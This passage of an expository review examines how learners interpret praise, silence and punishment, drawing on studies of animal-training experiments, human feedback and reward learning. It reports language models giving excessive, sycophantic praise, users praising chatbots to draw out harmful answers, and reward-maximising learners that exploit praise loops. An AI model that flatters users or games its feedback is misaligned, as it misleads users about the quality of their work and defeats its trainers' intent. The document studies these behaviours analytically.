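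More recent work mostly uses this framework as a common format for different kinds of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, in ten simulated environments such as walking robots and motorway driving. They applied reward-rational choice to the comparative kinds, at first with β infinite, and then tested how added noise affected learning. Several kinds of feedback led to good performance. But their simulated ratings, from 1 to 10, were based on the total reward a stretch of behaviour earned, so they leave out the dependence on expectations that Jeon and colleagues had built into praise. Because programs generated all the feedback, the study also can't show whether people choose feedback as the framework assumes.

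Feedback from real users suggests that what they want can differ from what a developer would call good work. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared 1,000 user messages that led to praise with 1,000 random ones in each of two collections of chatbot conversations. They found that the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When they read examples, they found users praising chatbots for not refusing improper requests.

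Praise also meant different things in the two collections. In WildChat, which records people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written. In LMSYS, which comes from a site where people test and rank models, they were the worst written, and many came from users who praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful. A chatbot that took all praise as a sign of quality would be misled by those users. The size of these differences is uncertain, though, because Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the praise, and on their more demanding test it told praise, criticism and neither apart only 55% of the time.

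### Informative silence

An evaluator who says nothing has also made a choice. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this into a model of people training a virtual animal. The trainer has a target behaviour in mind and decides whether the learner's latest action matches it, making a mistake with probability ε. If she thinks the action is right, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it is wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment. Therefore:

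P(reward | right) = (1 − ε)(1 − μ+)

P(reward | wrong) = ε(1 − μ+)

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

The likelihood ratio of a reward is (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the trainer's error rate, since the factor 1 − μ+ cancels. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, a reward multiplies the odds that the action was right by nine, however often she gives rewards. Her strategy affects only what the learner can infer from her silence. The table shows this for a learner who starts at 50%, with ε = 0.1.

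| Strategy | μ+ | μ− | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the action was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (usually rewards and punishes) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

If a reviewer writes "Good" under most functions she likes and nothing under the rest, she probably didn't like a submission that she returns without comment. If a colleague comments only on faults, the same silence suggests that the colleague found none.

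A learner who doesn't know the trainer's strategy can infer it along with the target behaviour. Once explicit feedback has shown her which action is right in one situation, she can check when the trainer stayed silent in that situation and use that to interpret the trainer's silence in others. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm does this by averaging over all possible values of μ+ and μ−.

They tested their algorithms online by asking people to train an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. The rats could appear in twelve places, and the dog could run in four directions. In the first study, the dog learned a completely correct policy in 53% of sessions when the algorithm used the model above with an assumed strategy, compared with 17% and 19% when it treated feedback as a number to maximise. In the second study, the algorithm that inferred the trainer's strategy succeeded in 50%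 of sessions, compared with 23% for the one that assumed a strategy. The two did about equally well early on, which fits the explanation that an algorithm must collect some feedback before it can infer a strategy. However, many volunteers dropped out, and only 26 of the 43 in the second study finished training even one dog.

Loftin and colleagues classified 125 trainers as reward-focused, 93 as balanced, 6 as punishment-focused and 3 as inactive. That adds up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two studies, so some people may have been counted more than once. Even so, reward-focused training was common. A learner who ignored silence would often have missed the only negative feedback that reward-focused trainers gave.

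### Praise for improvement

In Loftin and colleagues' model, feedback depends only on the latest action and the target behaviour, not on how the learner behaved before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), written by a team that included several of the same researchers, showed that this assumption is false.

People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the fastest route that avoided green squares. Participants were first told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the best route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and +50, for generous reward. Each dog behaved as described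 in the first two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the detour.

The researchers compared feedback on the first step of the third round, which was the same step for all three dogs. It averaged +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good. The last two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the first. A dog that took praise to mean its action was correct would have learned the detour.

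MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the green route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually takes the green route, 0 for one that usually takes the detour and −4 for one that usually takes the best route.

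This account explains why feedback changed sign between the bad and good dogs, but it fits the alright dogs less well. Taking the detour again was neither better nor worse than their past behavior, so their feedback should have averaged around zero, but it was the most negative of the three groups. Participants may have been punishing the lack of progress, or comparing the dog's choice with the best route as well as with its past behavior.

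If trainers do base their feedback on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour, praise should fade as the learner improves, because good actions become usual. So a learner who once heard "Good" for every working function and now hears nothing may have become reliable. On Loftin and colleagues' model, the same silence from a reviewer who usually rewards good work would suggest that the learner has started making mistakes.

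People's feedback depends on more than the learner's overall performance. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, had 243 people teach a programmed learner to find one object among 64. The objects differed in six features, such as colour and shape, each with two values. The target was worth 100 points, and every other object was worth 1. The teachers could respond only by rating each choice on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", which the researchers coded from −2 to 2.

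Every learner began by choosing an object that shared nothing with the target, then one with the right shape, then one with the right shape and colour. On the fourth trial, every learner chose an object that again shared two features with the target, but not the same two. If teachers judged only how close a choice was to the target, these choices should have received the same feedback. Feedback averaged −0.27 for learners who kept the right shape, −0.93 for those who kept the right colour but lost the shape, and −1.32 for those who got two new features right but lost both old ones.

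A teacher who wanted to convey as much information as possible should have been most positive about the two new features. Sarin and Cushman think the teachers were trying to establish common ground by encouraging learners to keep what they had already got right, starting with the shape, which had been right twice. More simply, teachers may have disliked seeing the learner undo its progress. Either way, blame for the fourth choice was evidence about what the learner had given up, and a learner who took "bad" to mean "far from the target" would have wrongly discarded two correct features.

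### Praise and ability

Since feedback often depends on expectations, a learner can use it to infer what the evaluator expected of her. Praise can therefore be bad news about how able the evaluator thinks she is. If two students solve an easy problem and the teacher congratulates only one, neither learns anything about the answer from the praise, since they already know it is right. But an observer might conclude that the teacher thought the praised student less able, and so found her success more impressive. Blame for failing can suggest that the teacher thinks the student is able enough to have done better.

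Sarin and Cushman report that studies by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others found that people often draw very different conclusions about their competence depending on whether the feedback comes from a teacher who already knew their ability. Psychologists call this the paradoxical effect of praise and blame, and much of the research on it goes back to Meyer's work around 1980.

Bayes' rule makes the effect less paradoxical. Suppose the teacher praises success on an easy problem 80% of the time if she considers the student weak and 20% of the time if she considers him able. If he initially thinks she is equally likely to hold either view, praise should make him 80% confident that she considers him weak. His conclusion about his actual ability should depend on how well she knows him. If he initially thinks he is equally likely to be weak or able, and her opinion of a student is right three times in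 four, his probability that he is weak should rise from 50% to 65%. If her opinion is no better than chance, it should stay at 50%.

On a hard problem whose answer the student can't check, the same praise might raise his opinion of himself, because it is evidence that he succeeded as well as evidence of low expectations. The overall effect depends on which evidence is stronger.

### Kind and indiscriminate evaluators

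Some evaluators praise poor work to be kind. The exponential formula for choices can also describe this politeness. Suppose a reviewer chooses between "Good" and "Bad", giving weight φ to being accurate and weight 1 − φ to being kind. An accurate verdict scores 1 for accuracy, and "Good" scores 1 for kindness. With β at 3, she praises 95% of working code whatever φ is, because accuracy and kindness both favour "Good". When the code is broken, accuracy favours "Bad" while kindness still favours "Good".

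| Weight on accuracy (φ) | "Good" about broken code | "Good" multiplies the odds that the code works by | "Bad" divides those odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 5.2 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.9 | 11 |
| 0 | 95% | 1 | 1 |

As a reviewer starts to care about kindness, her praise loses value as evidence much faster than her blame does. If she cares equally about accuracy and kindness, a learner should barely react to her "Good" but take her "Bad" very seriously. The reviewer at the bottom of the table cares only about kindness, so her rare "Bad" is an accident that carries no information about the code.

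The learner can estimate how kind a reviewer is by comparing the reviewer's past verdicts with the quality of the work. Even young children seem to do something like this. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) compared a teacher whose praise had depended on the quality of the work with one who had praised indiscriminately. Adults and four- and five-year-olds were more likely to trust praise from the selective teacher.

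Suppose a rational learner has seen both teachers judge four good drawings and four bad ones. The selective teacher praised only the good ones, and the other teacher praised all eight. If the learner began by treating every rate of praise as equally likely, she should estimate each teacher's rate for each kind of drawing by adding one to the number praised and two to the total. For the selective teacher this gives 5/6 for good drawings and 1/6 for bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. For the indiscriminate teacher both rates are 5/6, a likelihood ratio of 1. The children's preference agrees with this calculation, though they needn't have done anything so exact. Their preference would be harder to explain if they valued praise only because it is pleasant, unless they found the indiscriminate teacher's praise less pleasant.

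Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation*, argued against defining praise purely as verbal reinforcement. In their review, praise can raise motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the benefits they describe depend on the child finding the praise sincere. They also say that the standards and expectations praise conveys matter.

Language models now evaluate a great deal of people's work, often generously. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this praise is excessive. They gave four models contributions of known quality from imaginary users, such as a five-year-old or an engineer solving an arithmetic problem. A language model then scored the praise in each response, from low for a plain "That's correct" to high for calling an idea brilliant.

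The researchers also estimated how much praise each contribution deserved. In their formula, warranted praise rises with the quality of the contribution minus the ability expected of the user, and any praise beyond that is excess. They fitted the formula to their own judgements of 1,000 responses. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed with those judgements only moderately, so the exact rates of excess are somewhat uncertain. By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It was rare for chemistry and economics questions and common for moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4's rate reached 53.9%.

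For a user who wants to know whether her work is good, the total amount of praise matters more than how much of it was excessive. The models praised between 68% and 88% of contributions. If half of all contributions were good and half bad, a model that praised 88.2% of them would have to praise at least 76.4% of the bad ones, even if it praised every good one. The likelihood ratio of its praise would then be at most 1/0.764, or 1.3. The table gives this upper limit for all four models, based only on whether they gave praise.

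| Model | Responses with praise | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible confidence after praise, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 2.1 | 67% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 1.6 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.2% | 1.3 | 57% |

Users might learn more from how strong the praise is. When Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted interactions by the amount of praise warranted, the average warranted praise for GPT-5.4 rose almost 200-fold, from 0.04 in the lowest tenth to 8.12 in the highest. The praise it gave rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. A user who knew GPT-5.4's habits could still correct for this narrow range if it consistently gave stronger praise to better work, but not if the strength of its praise varied a lot between contributions of similar merit. The averages alone don't show which is the case.

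The study also found slight evidence of the paradoxical effect. On the reasoning questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised 67.7% of contributions from the users with the lowest expected ability and about 51% from those with the highest. Its praise is therefore weak evidence that it has classified the user as a beginner. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 55% and 60% across ability levels.

### Inference from punishment

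Punishment raises the same problem with higher stakes, because an observer may have to judge both whether an act was wrong and why someone punished it. People who punish often want others to draw conclusions from the punishment. According to research Sarin and Cushman review, people often choose a punishment for the message it sends, even if it is less harsh, and may not punish at all when the message would be ambiguous. They also tend to be satisfied only if the wrongdoer shows that she understood the message.

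Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a punisher is fair and a 30% chance that he is spiteful. A fair punisher punishes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of innocent ones, while a spiteful one punishes 80% of both. If the observer starts out 50% confident that an act was wrong, seeing it punished should raise that to 74% and lower her confidence that the punisher is fair from 70% to 59%. If she then learns that he is spiteful, her confidence that the act was wrong should return to 50%, because he was just as likely to punish an innocent act.

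Observers with different opinions of the act should draw very different lessons from the same punishment. One who was 90% sure the act was wrong should become 96% sure and keep her trust in the punisher at about 70%. Another who was 90% sure it was innocent should still be 76% sure of that, but her trust should fall to 34%. So a punishment meant to show a community that an act is wrong may mainly convince doubters that the punisher is unfair, even if they are rational.

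### When feedback cannot separate the possibilities

More feedback doesn't always resolve this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a reviewer praises about 70% of a learner's functions over several years. Perhaps 75% of the functions work, and the reviewer praises 90% of working code and 10% of broken code. Or perhaps only 40% work, and the reviewer praises 90% of working code and 57% of broken code. Both explanations predict the same rate of praise, so if the learner has only the verdicts, another thousand of them won't help her decide which is right. Statisticians say that the quality of her code is not identifiable from this data. She could find out by testing some of the functions and comparing the results with the verdicts.

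Feedback can also fail to identify what the evaluator wants. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use reward-rational choice to study how a teacher can convey a reward function to a robot. They show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some uncertainty about the reward. For example, if all of the learner's short functions work and all of her long ones are broken, praise can't show whether the reviewer values brevity or correctness. The paper's solution is to teach in several environments, each chosen to rule out reward functions that the others allow. In the code-review example, the reviewer could judge a long function that works.

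A learner can avoid the uncertainty by assuming a particular model of the evaluator, but if the model is wrong, she may become confidently mistaken. Suppose five polite colleagues independently review a broken function. Each praises 90% of working code and 80% of broken code, so there is about a one in three chance that all five will praise it. If they do, a learner who knew their habits and started out 50% confident that the function works would become 64% confident. If she wrongly assumed that they praised only 10% of broken code, she would become more than 99.99% confident. Jeon and colleagues similarly warn that a robot with a wrong model of a person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

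A learner's wrong assumption about her own ability can do similar damage. Suppose the reviewer is in fact responsive and only half of the learner's functions work, but she goes into every review 90% sure that her latest one does. Ten reviews will on average give her five "Good"s and five "Bad"s. If she gets that result, her probability that the reviewer is responsive will fall from 20% to under 2%, and she will end up ignoring verdicts that were right nine times out of ten. If she had also been uncertain about her own ability, the five "Bad"s could have lowered her opinion of her code instead.

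## Learners that interpret feedback and learners that maximise it

The learners discussed so far treat a verdict as evidence of something else, such as whether the code works or what the reviewer likes. A learner could instead try only to collect praise. Suppose a reviewer writes "Good" whenever a programmer fixes a bug, and complains half as strongly whenever a new bug appears. A programmer who takes "Good" to mean that the fix was right will fix the bugs and stop, but one who wants as much praise as possible can get more by repeatedly breaking and repairing the function for as long as the reviewer keeps responding.

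Ho and colleagues (2019) described both kinds of learner mathematically, then ran experiments to find out which kind people seem to have in mind when they teach.

### Two learners

In this setup, a learner in state s (a dog's position in a garden, say) takes an action a, and a teacher responds with feedback f, a number between −1 and 1. The teacher has a target policy π* in mind, which the learner can't see.

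The reward-maximising learner values an action by the feedback it will eventually bring:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + max E[γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …]

Here f₀ is the feedback on the action itself, f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on later actions, and E is the expected value. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later feedback. If γ is 0.9, praise one step away is worth 90% as much as praise now, and praise two steps away 81%. The "max" means the learner assumes it will later take whichever actions bring the most feedback. In every state, it takes the action with the highest Q.

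The evidence-using learner, which Ho and colleagues call "action-signaling", works out how probable each possible target policy is:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

This is Bayes' rule with one factor for each piece of feedback so far. For each action, the learner adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend it, then takes the action with the highest total.

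The evaluator model in their simulations is simple. The teacher's feedback depends only on whether the action was the right one, and its likelihood ratio works out as

P(f | right) / P(f | wrong) = exp(βf)

With β at 2, the value they used, feedback of +1 multiplies the odds that the action was right by 7.4, and feedback of −0.5 divides them by 2.7. Feedback of 0 leaves the odds unchanged, so this learner learns nothing from silence, unlike a learner that knows its trainer's habits.

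Neither learner is more rational in the sense of holding coherent probabilities, since a reward maximiser can also have coherent beliefs about which actions bring praise. The learner that treats feedback as evidence needs a goal as well as a posterior, because knowing what the teacher wants doesn't by itself give the learner a reason to do it. Ho and colleagues supply that goal through the rule for choosing actions.

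### Why a single choice cannot tell them apart

Suppose a teacher wants a child to press the left of two levers, so she gives +1 for pressing left and −0.5 for pressing right. After trying each lever once, a reward-maximising child will keep pressing left because +1 is more than −0.5. An evidence-using child who has also tried each lever once, and who uses the evaluator model above, will be about 95% sure that left is correct. He will press left too, so someone watching can't tell which kind of child he is.

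Longer tasks have the same problem if the learner cares only about the next piece of feedback (γ = 0). Q(s, a) is then just the feedback on the action, so the best-rewarded action is also the one with the most evidence in its favour. Ho and colleagues note that most studies of reward learning ask participants to choose between "slot machines", with no sequence of states to move through. Such studies can't show whether participants were interpreting feedback or trying to maximise it.

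### Positive reward cycles

The two learners can behave differently when they can retrace their steps. In one example, a path of two tiles, a gate and a porch, leads to a house. A dog's owner wants the dog to walk from the gate to the porch and into the house, where the lesson ends. She gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for a step back from the porch to the gate.

A dog at the gate can walk straight in, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 if his discount rate is 0.9. Or he can go back and forth between gate and porch for ever. If V is the value of doing that, then

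V = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × V

which gives V = 0.55/0.19, or about 2.9. When he reaches the porch, going into the house pays 1 once. Turning back costs 0.5 but puts him at the gate again, with 2.9 to come one step later, so it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.9, or about 2.1. A reward-maximising dog therefore never goes into the house.

A dog on the same porch that treats feedback as evidence only has to work out whether to go on or turn back. If he turns back and gets scolded, he should be about 73% sure that going on is right. The next time he reaches the porch he goes in, and the praise he gets makes him about 95% sure.

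Ho and colleagues call a loop like this a positive reward cycle, a term from a 1999 paper on reinforcement learning by Ng, Harada and Russell. They also prove that a reward maximiser will not learn a target behaviour if the teacher's feedback contains such a cycle. A reward maximiser ends up with the most valuable behaviour from every state, so it won't learn the target behaviour if some loop is worth more.

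A teacher who realised that her dog was collecting treats could easily break the cycle by punishing him more for turning back or praising him less for reaching the porch.

| Feedback | Value of entering the house | Value of turning back | What the maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step forward, −0.5 for turning back | 1 | 2.1 | Loops |
| The same, but −0.8 for turning back | 1 | 0.91 | Enters |
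| The same, but only +0.5 for reaching the porch | 1 | 0.76 | Enters |

A dog that treats feedback as evidence would go into the house under all three schedules. So if people who teach with rewards and punishments leave loops that a learner could repeat for net reward, they are probably not designing their feedback for a far-sighted reward maximiser.

### How people teach

In Experiment 1a, 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles were garden. Participants saw each possible move once, each time by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

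The largest loop Ho and colleagues examined took a dog two tiles up the path, one tile along it, down through the garden and back to the start. Participants punished the steps into the garden, but their rewards for the other steps outweighed the punishments, and the whole loop earned +1.20 on average.

A participant might have thought that dogs mind a scolding much more than they enjoy praise, in which case the total would mean little. So Ho and colleagues also asked whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to no feedback. For example, 35 of the 39 participants thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. By combining these answers with the feedback participants gave, the researchers concluded that 36 of the 39 had "knowingly" produced at least one positive cycle. "Knowingly" is a little strong, because nobody asked the participants whether a dog would walk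 in circles, and for the shortest loops, back and forth along the path, the researchers counted any case in which both steps earned a reward.

Shocks and treats seem more like reinforcement than scolding and praise do, and a scale that mixes them might have confused people. In Experiment 1b, therefore, 40 people used a scale from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 used a scale from harsh scolding to strong praise. In the first group 36 people produced a cycle, and in the second 35 did. People evidently used shocks and biscuits much as they used scolding and praise, but because nearly everyone produced a cycle, a difference between the groups would have been hard to detect from this count.

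Only some of these teachers fit the evidence-using account closely. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants of Experiment 1a by their patterns of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Eleven of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal. Perhaps they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

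The exact split depends on the method. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues had already analysed the same responses with a different measure of similarity. They found two groups of 17, with five people left over, and only one participant taught in the way that would suit a reward maximiser.

Teachers who reward every path tile create the easiest cycles, because a dog can earn a treat with every step by pacing up and down. Such teaching counts against the idea that people teach for reward maximisers, but it doesn't support the idea that they teach for simple evidence-using learners either. If a dog takes praise to mean that a move was correct, and gets equal praise for walking towards the house and away from it, he has no reason to prefer one direction. He would need a better model of his teacher, in which praise can also mean "you may walk here".

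### Do teachers ever remove the cycles?

Praise usually fades as a learner improves, so feedback on isolated moves by 24 different dogs is not much like real teaching. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog whose improvement the researchers had scripted. When the dog walked the large loop after two days of perfect performance, participants' feedback on the loop still added up to +0.67 on average.

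Experiment 2b is less favourable to Ho and colleagues' argument. The dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the loop's net reward fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. Participants still rewarded each correct step along the path by about 0.43, so shorter loops may still have earned a positive net reward. Ho and colleagues also observe that anyone who wanted to remove the large loop could have made its total clearly negative. But the result shows that a loop can lose most of its net reward over time, whether or not the teacher intends it. If people praise improvement, as other dog-training experiments suggest, their rewards for familiar steps would shrink even if they had never thought about loops.

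Experiment 3 tested the point more directly by letting the learners exploit the feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people trained a program for ten game days. Two thirds of them trained one of four reward-maximising programs, and the rest trained one of two evidence-using programs. Two versions presented the program as a dog, and the third presented it as Alex, a four-year-old with muddy feet who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on the white carpet.

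In all three versions, people taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path but were much better at getting the evidence-using learners to the end. Many reward maximisers went back and forth collecting praise. Their teachers didn't cut the rewards for steps along the path any more than the other teachers did. In the first version, people even gave slightly larger rewards to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting rewards.

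A reward maximiser could learn the task. Ho and colleagues had simulated a teacher who punished entering the garden and walking backwards, and gave a large reward only for reaching the house. All six programs eventually learned from that teacher.

Participants who persisted with step-by-step praise may have expected a short-sighted learner rather than an interpreting one. Rewarding every correct step works well for a dog that thinks only about the next treat, and the feedback looks the same as feedback meant as signals. The question about scoldings and praises doesn't rule this out, because a dog might like a sequence of feedback without being able to plan a route that produces it. Experiment 3 is better evidence, since participants could see their dogs going round in circles and still didn't change how they gave feedback. But they had at most 100 steps to notice the problem and fix it, whereas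 a real owner has months.

### From teaching to learning

The people in these experiments were teachers, and the learners were programs. Ho and colleagues say that their two models do not describe the participants. The results therefore suggest that people expect learners to interpret their feedback, but do not show whether any learners do. A related study, *Punishment*, also concerns expectations. It found that people expected a punishment that carried a message but imposed no loss on the offender would work as well as one that did impose a loss.

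Ho and colleagues suggest that children and dogs probably treat feedback as signals, since they do learn from people and people seem to teach with signals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the reward maximisers in the experiments had no source of reward except feedback. Real dogs also get tired, and may want to go indoors anyway. Suppose that in the example of the gate and the porch, we subtract 0.2 from the dog's reward for the effort of each step. Going into the house is then worth 0.8 and turning back only about 0.67, so a pure reward maximiser goes in, although the same feedback kept him outside before. A dog who learns the route from a teacher's praise could therefore be interpreting the feedback or maximising it.

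### Should learners interpret feedback?

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people ought to interpret the social feedback they receive. They rely on a distinction between reward and value. Reward is a feature of an experience, such as the taste of honey. Value is a prediction of future reward. Opening a honey jar has value because it leads to the taste, and once the jar is empty, a learner who tracks value should stop opening it.

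They then describe two cases in which praise doesn't seem to work like honey. Maria, a toddler, is trying to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then has to leave, and Maria keeps trying until she succeeds. Allen's mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen goes on writing that way and comes to enjoy it. If praise were only a reward, both should have lost interest once it stopped. Their persistence makes sense if they took the praise as information about value, a sign that what they were doing would lead to something good.

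The distinction also helps explain the mistake made by the dog on the porch. If the owner's praise for reaching the porch means "this leads to the house", it refers to the same good outcome as her praise for going in. A dog who adds the two together counts that outcome twice, and one who keeps leaving the porch and coming back counts it again each time she praises him.

*Social is special* adds that research treating social feedback as ordinary reward has often disappointed. Attempts in the 1950s and 1960s to explain children's upbringing by conditioning lost support. Biologists who expected to find animals rewarding and punishing one another found few cases. When people trained machines designed to maximise reward, the machines often unlearned their lessons or picked up unintended behaviour.

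Roboticists have since tried both approaches. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, distinguish reward shaping, which adds a person's feedback to the robot's reward, from policy shaping, which uses the feedback to infer what the person wants the robot to do. They report that policy shaping has generally performed better, because it doesn't change the robot's reward and so doesn't stop the robot from settling on the right behaviour.

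These reasons for interpreting feedback are good ones for a learner who wants what her teacher wants, or expects to benefit from it, but they are weaker for a learner with other aims. Allen has something to gain from writing clearly, but it isn't obvious what Fido, the dog in Ho and colleagues' examples, gains by keeping off the flowerbeds. If he cares only about biscuits, he does best by walking in circles, even though this disappoints his owner.

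Maria and Allen are also imaginary, and a reward maximiser might behave as they do. Maria may want whatever is in the box, and Allen may have found that other readers like clear sentences too. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter would have to stop the praise in a setting where the behaviour brought no other benefit.

### Praise in the brain

Brain imaging seems at first to favour the reward-maximising view. Both papers cite studies in which social rewards, such as a smile, activated some of the same brain regions as money or food. Some scientists have concluded that the brain uses a "common neural currency" for all rewards. If praise and money have the same effect on the brain, one might expect people to learn from them in the same way.

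Ho and colleagues reply that how the brain represents a reward is a separate question from how a person learns about it. A learner could work out what the teacher's praise implies and then represent the conclusion just as she would if she had discovered it herself. On this account, activity in the reward regions could result from interpreting the praise, so it wouldn't show that the learner hadn't interpreted it.

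The reply works as a defence, but it isn't evidence that people interpret praise. Ho and colleagues treat whether they do as an open empirical question. One would expect the same imaging results whether people simply enjoy praise, draw conclusions from it, or do both.

### Fitting models to human learners

A more direct method is to give people feedback while they learn and see which model best predicts their choices. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023), in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Participants solved a four-disc version ten times. In one condition, a program displayed "good move +2" after each move towards the target arrangement and "bad move −2" after each move away from it.

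Participants who received feedback solved 91.5% of the puzzles within the allowed number of moves, compared with 58% for those who received none. When everyone then tried a five-disc version without feedback, the figures were 41% and 28%. So some of the benefit outlasted the feedback, as it did for Maria and Allen. But solving the harder puzzle also earned points, so a participant who cared only about her score still had a reason to use what she had learned.

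Gupta and colleagues then compared four models of how the participants might have used the feedback. All four assume that people mostly choose the moves that seem best to them but sometimes make mistakes. The researchers scored each model with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each number they had to estimate, so lower scores are better. The table gives each model's average score over the six groups of puzzles, for the version of the analysis in which only eight arrangements of the discs could be rewarding in themselves.

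| Model | What the player does with feedback | Average AIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores it | 39.1 |
| 2 | Adds it to the move's long-term value | 24.4 |
| 3 | Adds it to the move's immediate reward | 39.1 |
| 4 | Uses it in place of the move's long-term value | 25.0 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that people treat feedback as a sign of how well a move serves their long-term strategy. Model 2 had the best AIC in all six groups in this version. In a second version, which allowed all 81 arrangements to be rewarding, it had the best AIC in five of the six groups, but Model 4 scored best in every group on a criterion that penalises complexity more heavily. This is unsurprising, since Model 4 has one number to estimate and Model 2 has 82.

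The comparison favours interpretation over reward, but the feedback left Model 3 little room to do better than Model 1. A move towards the target earned 2 points and a move back lost 2, so going back and forth earned nothing, and most routes collected much the same total. For a player who planned ahead and simply counted feedback as reward, it would hardly change which moves looked best. Model 3 therefore makes nearly the same predictions as Model 1, and their scores are almost identical.

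Model 4 is also hard to classify. A player who always picks the move with the best feedback might be treating the feedback as a reliable guide to long-term value, or might just want the next +2. Gupta and colleagues say that some participants may have been maximising their feedback directly. They also show that Model 2's predictions are identical to those of a model in which feedback leads a player to favour the praised move without changing her opinion of its long-term value.

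Another problem is that the feedback marks the moves that lead towards the target, so any model that includes it will tend to fit people who play well, for whatever reason. Gupta and colleagues fitted the four models only to participants who had received feedback. If Model 2 also fitted better than Model 1 for the participants who had received none, much of its advantage would have nothing to do with how people use feedback. For now, the study is good evidence that feedback improves play, but only weak evidence about whether people interpret it.

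### One event, two lessons

Two learners can learn different things from the same praise, so the difference between them matters to anyone measuring its effect. Suppose two programmers fix the same bug and each is told "Good". The evidence-using programmer becomes more confident that the reviewer wanted that fix, while the reward-maximising programmer becomes more confident that fixing bugs brings praise. Both gain information from the word if they were uncertain beforehand and update by Bayes' rule.

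A programmer could also be both kinds of learner at once. Similarly, Ho and colleagues suggest that teachers may often mix the two strategies. They also argue that a reward's power to signal correctness depends on its being pleasant in itself. If praise were an arbitrary signal, a teacher could just as well use shocks to mean "right" and biscuits to mean "wrong", but hardly anyone would find that natural. So evidence that people draw conclusions from praise does not show that its pleasantness has no effect.

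If both programmers go on to fix a second bug, their behaviour doesn't show which lesson each one learned. The difference might show if the reviewer announced that she would write no more comments. The evidence-using programmer would still know what the reviewer wanted, and would keep fixing bugs if she cared about that. The reward-maximising programmer would have no further reason to fix them.

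## Whether a reward is itself a kind of evidence

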